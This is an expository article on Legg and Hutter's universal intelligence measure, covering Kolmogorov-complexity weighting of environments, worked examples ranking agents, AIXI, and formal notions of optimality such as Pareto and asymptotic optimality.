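# Universal measures of intelligence and whether any agent can handle every environment

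## Agents, environments and program length

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent performs across every environment that a computer program could describe. An agent is anything that acts and gets feedback, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the measure in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) because human intelligence tests are not suited to machines. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and the memory and arithmetic items in some tests are trivial for a computer.

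Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and settled on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula turns that phrase into a number by adding up an agent's success in all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the number measures intelligence and whether anyone could build an agent that would score well.

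The formula takes its account of agents and environments from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. Its idea of a "simple" environment comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

### A game with two coins

Legg and Hutter illustrate the framework with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong, and the game continues.

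The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is an *action*. What comes back has two parts, an *observation* (how many heads came up) and a *reward* (1 for the dollar, 0 for nothing). The two sides take turns, and the record of everything they have exchanged up to some moment is the *history*. In cycle $k$ the agent receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, then takes an action $a_k$. The environment goes first by convention, so in the coin game $o_1$ and $r_1$ carry no information.

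Formally, both sides are rules that give odds. An agent, written $\pi$, gives the odds of each possible next action for every history so far: $\pi(a_2 \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2)$ is the chance of the second action given everything before it. An environment, written $\mu$, does the same for the next observation and reward. With two fair coins, no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time and one head comes up half the time, whatever the player guessed. The rewards then look like this:

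| Guess | 0 heads (odds 1/4) | 1 head (odds 1/2) | 2 heads (odds 1/4) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

An agent that always guesses 1 does as well as any agent can. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the environment is different and has a different $\mu$. Two heads now come up 81% of the time, one head 18% and none 1%, so the agent that always guesses 1 wins fewer than one round in five. More generally, if $p$ is each coin's chance of heads, guessing 2 beats guessing 1 when $p^2 > 2p(1-p)$, that is, when $p > 2/3$. By symmetry, guessing 0 is best when $p < 1/3$.

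The agent does not know $p$ at the start, but it sees the coins after every round, even when it loses. It can therefore keep a tally and change its guess once the share of heads is clearly above two thirds. This strategy loses very little if the coins are fair and gains a lot if they are not.

The agent can keep a tally because $\pi$ takes the whole history as input. Environments can also depend on the whole history. For example, $\mu$ could use fair coins for a thousand rounds and loaded ones afterwards, or make the coins depend on what the agent guessed ten rounds earlier. Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the latest observation and action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) argue in *Measuring universal intelligence* that a general measure cannot assume this, since in many real problems the agent cannot observe the whole situation.

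The definitions also don't specify how the agent or the environment works internally. The agent $\pi$ could be a program, a person pressing buttons, or a function that no program can compute. The definitions do require the sets of possible actions and perceptions to be finite. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) explains that an agent should not be able to send or receive unlimited information in a single cycle.

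### Why reward can stand for a goal

An agent needs a goal, and reward can provide one. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it, such as a correct guess or a won game. Animal trainers use treats in the same way. A designer could instead build the goal into the agent, but then the agent would have that one goal permanently. A tester could explain the goal in words, but the agent would have to understand language, and Legg and Hutter observe that this approach fails even with a dog or a cat.

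A tester who wants to set a different goal therefore only has to change the environment. The drawback, which Legg and Hutter take from research on animals, is that an agent with a low score may have failed at the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for the conjecture to hold, without confirming or refuting it outright. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), that analysis extends to agents that use their whole history and to environments they can only partly observe, which is the setting here.

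The conditions exclude some goals, such as those whose outcomes are incomparable or have no common scale (*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A single number can't capture the aims of someone who wants to be a good parent and a good painter but refuses to say how much of one would make up for less of the other. This exclusion is probably acceptable in a measure of intelligence, because the tester chooses the goals. But "goals" in the informal definition has a slightly narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

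The physical world doesn't supply rewards. Legg and Hutter grant that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and that humans do this interpreting internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. They still keep reward outside the agent, because an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum. It would be more accurate to add a third component, a goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they fold this into the environment for convenience. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has environments produce only observations and uses a separate function to assign a reward to each pair of action and observation.

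### Adding up reward over time

Comparing two agents in one environment requires a rule for adding up their rewards, and which agent is better depends on how much the rule counts later rewards. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and sticks with it. A second agent spends 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36. The second agent catches up at cycle 640 and leads after that.

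The standard answer in reinforcement learning is *discounting*. Pick a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the reward in cycle $i$ by $\gamma^i$, so that rewards count for less the later they come. The agent's *value* in the environment is then

$$V_\mu^\pi(\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots\right],$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ could produce together, each weighted by its probability. The fraction in front keeps the result between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead and for about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead, so in practice the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles out.

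Legg and Hutter regard any such horizon as a defect, because some task will always need a longer one. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. Worse, $\gamma$ is a free parameter, and they wanted one measure of intelligence instead of a family of them. So they dropped discounting and required that the total reward an environment gives over all time never exceed 1. Value is then the expected total reward, $V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_i r_i\right) \le 1$.

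The Two Coins Game breaks this condition, since it can pay a dollar a round forever. Shrinking the rewards over time fixes this, and there are many ways to do it. Suppose round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$, so that the first round offers half of the total reward. With the coins that land heads nine times in ten, an agent that guesses 1 for ten rounds and 2 from then on has a value of about 0.18. This is hardly better than never switching, because almost no reward is left after round ten. If round $k$ instead pays $0.01 \times 0.99^{k-1}$, which also adds up to 1, about 90% of the reward is still available after round ten, and the same agent has a value of about 0.75.

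These are two different environments under the definition, even though the coins are identical. An agent has to learn quickly to do well in one, but has more time in the other. How much to value the future now depends on the collection of environments instead of the scoring rule.

### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter limit "a wide range of environments" to the *computable* ones, meaning those whose odds a program could work out given unlimited time and memory. They don't include every possible rule $\mu$ because there are uncountably many, and most have no finite description, so nobody could run an agent in them on a computer. Most would also lack any structure for an agent to learn.

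Environments can still involve chance, as long as their probabilities are computable. A very short program can state that each side of a coin has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict a typical run of tosses. The restriction excludes environments such as a coin whose bias has an infinite decimal expansion that no program can generate. Legg and Hutter think the restriction is mild, because no known physical law is incomputable in this sense. They add that if such a law were discovered, a computable approximation to the universe would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

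To say how simple an environment is, they count the bits in the shortest program that describes it. Program length only makes sense relative to some computer, and the usual choice is a *universal Turing machine*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and a universal one can imitate any other Turing machine if it receives a description of that machine as part of its input. Most programming languages are universal in the same sense, apart from the limited memory of real hardware. The particular universal machine $\mathcal{U}$ on which program lengths are counted is the *reference machine*, and the *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $\mathcal{U}$ produce it:

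$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin tosses written as zeros and ones are another matter. A counting argument shows why. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Nearly all long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. (Looks can mislead, though. The first trillion binary digits of $\pi$ resemble coin tosses, and a short program prints them.)

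The same idea applies to environments. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments in a list and define an environment's complexity as the complexity of its number. The game with fair coins is very simple by this measure. If the coins' bias is a decimal with a thousand random digits, the program has to contain those digits, which adds over 3,000 bits. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with intricate rules that pays full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

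No program can compute $K$ for every input. Some short programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method identifies them. A search can therefore find shorter and shorter programs, but it has no general way to confirm that it has found the shortest.

### What happens on a different computer

The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ was arbitrary, and a different machine would give different lengths. The *invariance theorem* limits how different. Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$. Since $V$ is universal, some program $q$ makes $V$ imitate $U$. Now let $p$ be the shortest program that produces $x$ on $U$, and feed $V$ with $q$ followed by $p$. The machine $V$ imitates $U$ running $p$, and out comes $x$. Hence

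$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + l(q).$$

The interpreter $q$ is the same for every $x$, because one interpreter works for all programs. Swapping the two machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, with a different interpreter, so $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ differ by at most a constant that depends only on the two machines.

The theorem is more reassuring for large objects than for small ones. An interpreter of 100,000 bits is negligible next to a random string of a trillion bits, but it could be most of the total for something like a coin game. If one environment takes 200 bits on $U$ and another takes 210, the second could easily have the shorter program on $V$. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines, but the theorem does not limit its size.

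### Where the ideas came from

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1964) sought a general theory of prediction. He gave each sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Program length was an auxiliary concept in this work. In *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Gács and Vitányi (2011) credit him with inventing the concept and the invariance theorem before the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached similar conclusions independently and whose name the concept now bears. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) recalls using this theory to define the items of an intelligence test in work of 1998 and 2000, and names universal intelligence as a later proposal that followed the same approach. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial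 Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) extended Solomonoff's theory from predicting a sequence to choosing actions that change what comes next. This produced AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, and a way of ordering agents by intelligence, from which the universal intelligence measure developed. Legg and Hutter (2005) presented the measure in the two-page *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, two years before the full paper. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) have since turned the surrounding theory into a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

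An agent that keeps a tally of heads does well with any fixed pair of identical coins, given enough rounds. If the coins instead favour heads nine to one in odd rounds and tails nine to one in even rounds, the proportion of heads stays near one half, so the agent keeps guessing 1 and wins 18% of the time. An agent that also checks for alternation would do much better in this game, but would do badly in one built on some longer pattern. All of these games are computable, and most of them have quite short programs.

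## The Legg-Hutter formula and how it ranks agents

Every agent does better in some of these games than in others, so a general score has to combine the results. Legg and Hutter built their formula to match their informal definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. They reached that definition after surveying about 70 others, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a later paper on the measure.

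The psychologists' definitions that *Universal Intelligence* quotes tend to share three features. An individual interacts with something outside itself. It can succeed or fail, so it must have a goal. It also learns and adapts, which would be pointless if it already knew what it would face. The "wide range" of environments comes from this last feature. Other definitions list abilities, such as reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and leave open which ones an agent needs, since humans may lack some useful ones.

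### The formula term by term

The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's value in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The formula multiplies each value by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adds up the products.

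The cap on total reward, which replaced discounting, also keeps any environment from dominating the sum by offering huge rewards. But a shared maximum doesn't make rewards comparable across environments. Collecting half the reward in chess counts the same, per unit of weight, as collecting half the reward in a coin game. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies the substantive assumption here, that one can meaningfully compare different environments and combine them in one number.

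There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, from the rule $2k$. The rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but the marker would count 58 as wrong. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence, so a measure should reward agents for using it, at least on average.

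*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. The objection has some force, because the mathematics requires only that the weights have a finite sum. Many other sets of weights meet that requirement, including ones that favour some fairly complicated environments over simpler ones, so favouring simplicity is a further judgement about what intelligence is.

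The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program because a bit has two possible values. If you chose each bit by tossing a coin, each extra bit would halve your chance of producing the right program. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's therefore has about a thousandth of the weight.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight but also doubles the number of possible strings. If every string were a program for a different environment, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Legg and Hutter avoid this by using a *prefix* machine as the reference machine, which means that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. A sequence of coin tosses can then spell out at most one program, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1. Since an agent's value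 in each environment is also at most 1, so is its score.

Suppose we draw at most one environment at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and the agent gets no reward if none is drawn. The agent's score, $\Upsilon$, is then its expected total reward before the draw.

### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits (real programs are far longer). A specialist has mastered the most complex one but performs very poorly in the others. A generalist does well in the two simpler ones and poorly in the most complex one.

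| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

$$\Upsilon(\text{specialist}) = \tfrac{0.1}{4} + \tfrac{0.1}{8} + \tfrac{1.0}{32} \approx 0.069$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{generalist}) = \tfrac{0.8}{4} + \tfrac{0.6}{8} + \tfrac{0.2}{32} \approx 0.281$$

The generalist scores about four times as much. It also has the higher plain average, 0.53 to 0.40, so this comparison alone doesn't show the effect of the weights. A third agent with values of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.0 has the best plain average of the three, 0.73, but scores only 0.206. Its perfect values in the other two environments don't make up for its low value in the simplest one, which has the largest weight.

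An agent's score also limits what its values can be. A perfect agent would score 0.406 here. Any agent that scores 0.35 must have a value of at least 0.775 in the simplest environment, because perfect values in the other two would add only 0.156. Legg and Hutter similarly infer that a very high score on the full sum implies good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones.

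With realistic program lengths, the weights are much smaller. If the rules of chess and a program for the opponent took 1,000 bits together, perfect play would add about $10^{-301}$ to the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, counts this as a fault. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine the score almost completely. The figure of 100 is best taken as an illustration, since the right cut-off depends on the reference machine. But some cut-off must exist, because the total weight is finite, and so for any margin of error a finite set of environments determines the score to within that margin.

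### Complexity is not difficulty

Success in a complex environment adds little to an agent's Legg-Hutter score. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson described general intelligence as the ability to deal with cognitive complexity, which might suggest giving the hardest environments the most weight. But Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so a complex environment can still be easy. If it always gives the maximum reward, for example, doing nothing is a perfect solution.

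The formula bases each environment's weight on its complexity because the agent needs Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses, and each hypothesis is a model of the whole environment. A model that left out most of an intricate world could still be good enough to collect the reward, but it would describe that world falsely.

Weighting environments by difficulty would also make the sum infinite. If the weight depended only on the simplest good solution, all environments that always give the maximum reward would have the same weight, because the same do-nothing agent solves them all. There are infinitely many such environments, each with different observations for the agent.

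### Intelligence is not the same as success

An intelligent choice can turn out badly. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a questioner who lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?". He hands you the note if you say yes and pockets it if you say no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has worked out that yes is the better answer. But in round 13 the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck.

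Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. The formula gives the same result. To see why, we can compare a player who always says yes with one who says no only in round 13. We assume each note is worth 0.05, so all twenty are worth 1.

| Game | Always yes | No in round 13 only |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gun | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| With the gun | 0.60 | 0.95 |

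Being shot counts only as losing the remaining notes, because the formula has no negative rewards. Compared with a player who always says yes, the cautious player scores 0.35 more in the game with the gun and 0.05 less in the ordinary game. Always saying yes therefore scores higher across the two games if the game with the gun has less than a seventh of the ordinary game's weight. Three extra bits of program are enough to lower its weight that far, and a special rule for round 13 would surely take more than three. In another game, about as complex, the gun comes out for anyone who says *no* in round 13.

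### A ladder of agents

To show that the measure gives sensible results, *Universal Intelligence* compares a series of increasingly capable agents.

The first agent acts at random. Its value is above zero in environments that give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

The second agent is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It has a very high value in one environment with a tiny weight, and Legg and Hutter assume it has low values elsewhere. They had already told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that it would get a very weak score. They point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

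The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each pair of observation and action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise it picks at random. In the Two Coins Game it would soon find the guess that is rewarded most often. Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue, because many environments have at least some regularity that such a table can capture.

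The table learner fails in an environment that pays for alternation. There are two actions, *up* and *down*, and nothing to observe. Cycle $k$ pays $2^{-k}$ if the agent's last two actions were different and nothing if they were the same. The best strategy is simply to alternate. But the learner's table has only two entries, one for *up* and one for *down*, and neither action is better in itself. A fourth agent, which keeps its records by the last two steps instead of one, can find the pattern. (This environment matters a little less than its weight suggests. The first pair of actions to compare comes before cycle 3, so the most it can pay in total is 1/4.)

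The fourth agent, too, fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest, which earns a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in cycle $k$, or climb, which earns nothing. From the top it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding earns $2^{-k}$. Although rewards halve every cycle, repeatedly climbing and sliding earns over five times as much in the long run as resting. The table learner and the agent with two-step memory consider only the next reward, so according to Legg and Hutter they stay at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. The fifth agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

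The rewards make it possible to work out how much of the best possible total each kind of behaviour collects, starting from the bottom:

| Behaviour at the bottom of the slide | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Always climbs | 100% |
| Climbs 95% of the time (two-step lookahead, once settled) | 97% |
| Climbs half the time (random agent) | 68% |
| Climbs 5% of the time (shortsighted learners, once settled) | 25% |
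| Always rests | 19% |

The random agent does much better here than the two learners that rank above it. It also has an advantage in the alternation game because it changes its action half the time, while a table learner that has settled on one action changes it in only about one cycle in ten.

### Which rankings have a proof

None of the steps in this ranking has a proof. Legg and Hutter claim that the table learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments, and that each later agent scores higher than the one before it "in general". They never compare Deep Blue with the random agent. They also say that it is usually difficult to establish by theory which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

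The easiest way to prove that one agent ranks above another is to show that it does at least as well in every environment. This doesn't work for the random agent and the table learner because of the slide, which is simple enough that its weight is not negligible. The ranking can still be right, but it then depends on the whole infinite sum, which in turn depends on the reference machine.

The argument for ranking two-step memory above one-step memory has a similar gap. Legg and Hutter correctly argue that the larger table can adapt to any regularity that the smaller one can, but it may take much longer. With ten possible observations and two actions, a one-step table has 20 entries and a two-step table has 400, so the agent sees each entry far less often. The slower learner could score lower in environments where most of the reward comes early. Nobody can settle the ranking by computing the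 sum, because $K$ is not computable.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) modifies the measure by letting rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a mirror image that turns each reward into an equal punishment. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both and earns opposite totals. The paper proves that on some reference machines every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. On those machines the two totals get equal weight and cancel, so every agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. Examples include the random agent and a chess program that plays to win whatever the rewards are, since for every environment that rewards winning at chess there is another that punishes it. An agent that tends to collect punishments can score below 0.

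### Where humans would rank

The ranking does not include people. Legg and Hutter (2007) expected a person to spot and exploit the pattern in extremely simple environments, but did not know how well people would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. They said this was hard to know without experiments.

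Their doubt is reasonable, because people do best in worlds with objects, faces and language. A program for such a world is probably long, so the world has a tiny weight. The environments with large weights look more like the alternation game, with a few meaningless symbols and a short rule.

The question still has no numerical answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, use the score in *From AGI to ASI* to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum from human-level AI to far more capable systems. They define the human level informally, as the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and give no score for it. They call their use of the measure "not literal". For readers who find all computable tasks too broad, they suggest keeping only tasks of present or future human interest, or giving those tasks more weight. They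 warn that strictly limiting the tasks in this way would invalidate many of the theoretical guarantees for the highest-scoring agent.

### A later version of the formula

Later theoretical work often uses a slightly different definition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) brings back discounting. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the discounts for all future cycles must add up to a finite number. Rewards no longer have to shrink over time, so the Two Coins Game can pay a dollar every round forever. But someone has to choose the discounts, which the 2007 definition avoided. Legg and Hutter had considered and rejected one option, which multiplies the reward in cycle $i$ by $1/i^2$. Under this rule an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as people of 40 seldom plan more than 40 years ahead.

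The 2015 version also admits more environments. Previously, a program had to be able to compute an environment's probabilities to any desired accuracy. Now it only has to produce estimates that rise towards the true probabilities, even if nobody can tell how close they are. The probabilities of the next observation and reward may also add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. Leike and Hutter call this mainly a technical trick.

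They write the score as

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

The weights $w_\nu$ can be any positive numbers that add up to at most 1, and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is one choice. The mixture of all the environments with these weights is $\xi$. The second equality makes the lottery reading exact, because an agent's weighted average value over all environments equals its value in the single environment $\xi$.

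No agent can score exactly 0 or 1 on this scale, because one environment gives the full reward in every cycle and another gives none, whatever the agent does, and both have some weight. The lowest-scoring agent tries to collect as little reward as possible. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other. With suitably symmetric weights, the random agent scores 1/2. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, which chooses its actions by planning ahead in $\xi$.

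## The highest-scoring agent and the limits of optimality

AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence score, starts out knowing only that its environment is computable. Someone has to choose its reference machine and discounts, but everything else about it follows from the weighted mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an introduction to the theory, slightly overstates this by describing AIXI as having no adjustable parameters.

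### How AIXI chooses an action

Before each action, AIXI compares every computable environment with the history so far. An environment drops out if it gave no chance to something that has happened. The rest gain or lose weight according to how probable they made the observations and rewards that AIXI has received. Let $w_\nu$ be the starting weight of environment $\nu$, and let $\nu(h)$ be the probability it gives to the observations and rewards in the history $h$, given the actions in $h$. The new weight is

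$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\,\rho(h)}.$$

AIXI then considers every possible plan. A plan $\pi$ specifies an action for each history that could follow, so it can react to what happens on the way. AIXI works out the plan's value from now on in each remaining environment, $V_\nu^\pi(h)$, and averages these values using the new weights. It takes the first action of the best plan:

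$$a = \pi^*(h), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, V_\nu^\pi(h).$$

When the next observation and reward arrive, AIXI updates the weights and plans again. Even with two actions and two possible perceptions, there are about a million possible histories over the next ten steps, and AIXI has to consider them for infinitely many environments.

We can see how the calculation works in a smaller agent of the same kind, from Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). The agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its rewards starting at step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per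 step.

Always pressing the safe button has a value of 0.5. Testing the second button once at the start has an expected value of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$, so the agent should test it. Suppose it tests the button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button never gives reward is now 102/103. Another test would be worth at most $\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \approx 0.46$, so the agent presses the safe button forever. By the same calculation, the agent stops testing after any failure from step 9 on, so it fails at most ten times. If the second button starts giving reward after the last test, the agent collects half of the available reward from then on.

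### Why no agent scores higher

An agent's score is its value in $\xi$. AIXI maximises this value, so no agent can outscore AIXI if the score and AIXI use the same weights and discounts. Planning again after each observation doesn't lower AIXI's score, because the best original plan already assumed the weights that AIXI would have after that observation.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and predicted that it could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. Genewein and colleagues make the weaker claim that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although other agents can collect more reward in some individual environments.

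### Two doors

A simple example shows the gap between those two claims. Suppose an agent's first action is to choose between two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and the right door to a reward of 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped.

| Agent | Value if left is good | Value if right is good |
|---|---|---|
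| Goes left | 1 | 0 |
| Goes right | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every agent's two values add up to 1, so no agent does well in both environments. Intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Even a thousand rounds of experience before the choice wouldn't help if both environments produced the same observations in those rounds. The agent learns which environment it is in after going through a door, but by then it cannot go back.

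AIXI chooses a door based on its weights, which depend on the reference machine. The wrong door leads to a *trap*, a situation that an agent cannot leave and that permanently limits its reward. Because of traps, no agent can collect as much reward in every environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Researchers have therefore tried several weaker definitions of "optimal in every environment".

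### Pareto optimality

An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proves that an agent is Pareto optimal if it maximises a weighted average of its scores across environments, as AIXI does. If another agent matched AIXI everywhere and beat it somewhere, its weighted average would be higher than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI's is the maximum.

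Leike and Hutter later showed that the property is useless here because every agent has it, even one that never does anything. If a rival does better than this idle agent in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another environment, called a "buddy environment", can replay the observations and rewards of that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is to do nothing, and 0 forever otherwise. The idle agent beats its rival there, so the rival isn't at least as good in every environment.

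The same construction works for any agent and any rival. The new environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the agent is not. Restricting the class of environments doesn't easily fix the criterion. A buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes.

### Self-optimising agents

An agent is *self-optimising* in a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. Hutter's 2002 paper proves that if any agent is self-optimising in a class, then so is the agent that uses AIXI's method of planning in a weighted mixture of that class.

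It is possible in *ergodic Markov decision processes*. In these environments, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The playground slide has this structure, apart from its shrinking rewards. An agent that rests at the bottom for a hundred cycles has lost some reward, but it can still climb. Leike and Hutter note that planning in a mixture of such environments leads to optimal behaviour if the agent's horizon grows without limit, which gives the agent more and more time to make up the reward it loses on tests.

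No agent is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, because the class contains both versions of the two doors. An agent behind the wrong door averages 0 when it could have averaged 1.

### Optimal from here on

A weaker standard ignores what the agent has already lost. It compares the agent's value from its present position with the best value anyone could achieve from there:

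$$V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h).$$

An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. An agent behind the wrong door meets both standards, since no action there is better than any other.

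Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" always pays 0.5, "down" always pays 0, and the agent discounts by 0.95. Going down six times in a row would cut the agent's value at the first of those moves to at most 0.37. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore, after some cycle, never go down six times in a row.

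Suppose a second environment is identical up to that cycle, but after it, the sixth "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. An agent that chose "down" from then on would have a value of about 0.77. The original agent gets the same rewards as in the first environment, so it behaves the same way and never discovers the new rewards, and its value stays at or below 0.5.

The weak standard can be met in some cases. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of deterministic computable environments and usually acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, it starts a burst of about $\log k$ random actions with probability $1/k$. The bursts must keep getting longer because an environment's reward could otherwise require a sequence of actions longer than any burst. They also become rare enough that their effect on the average disappears.

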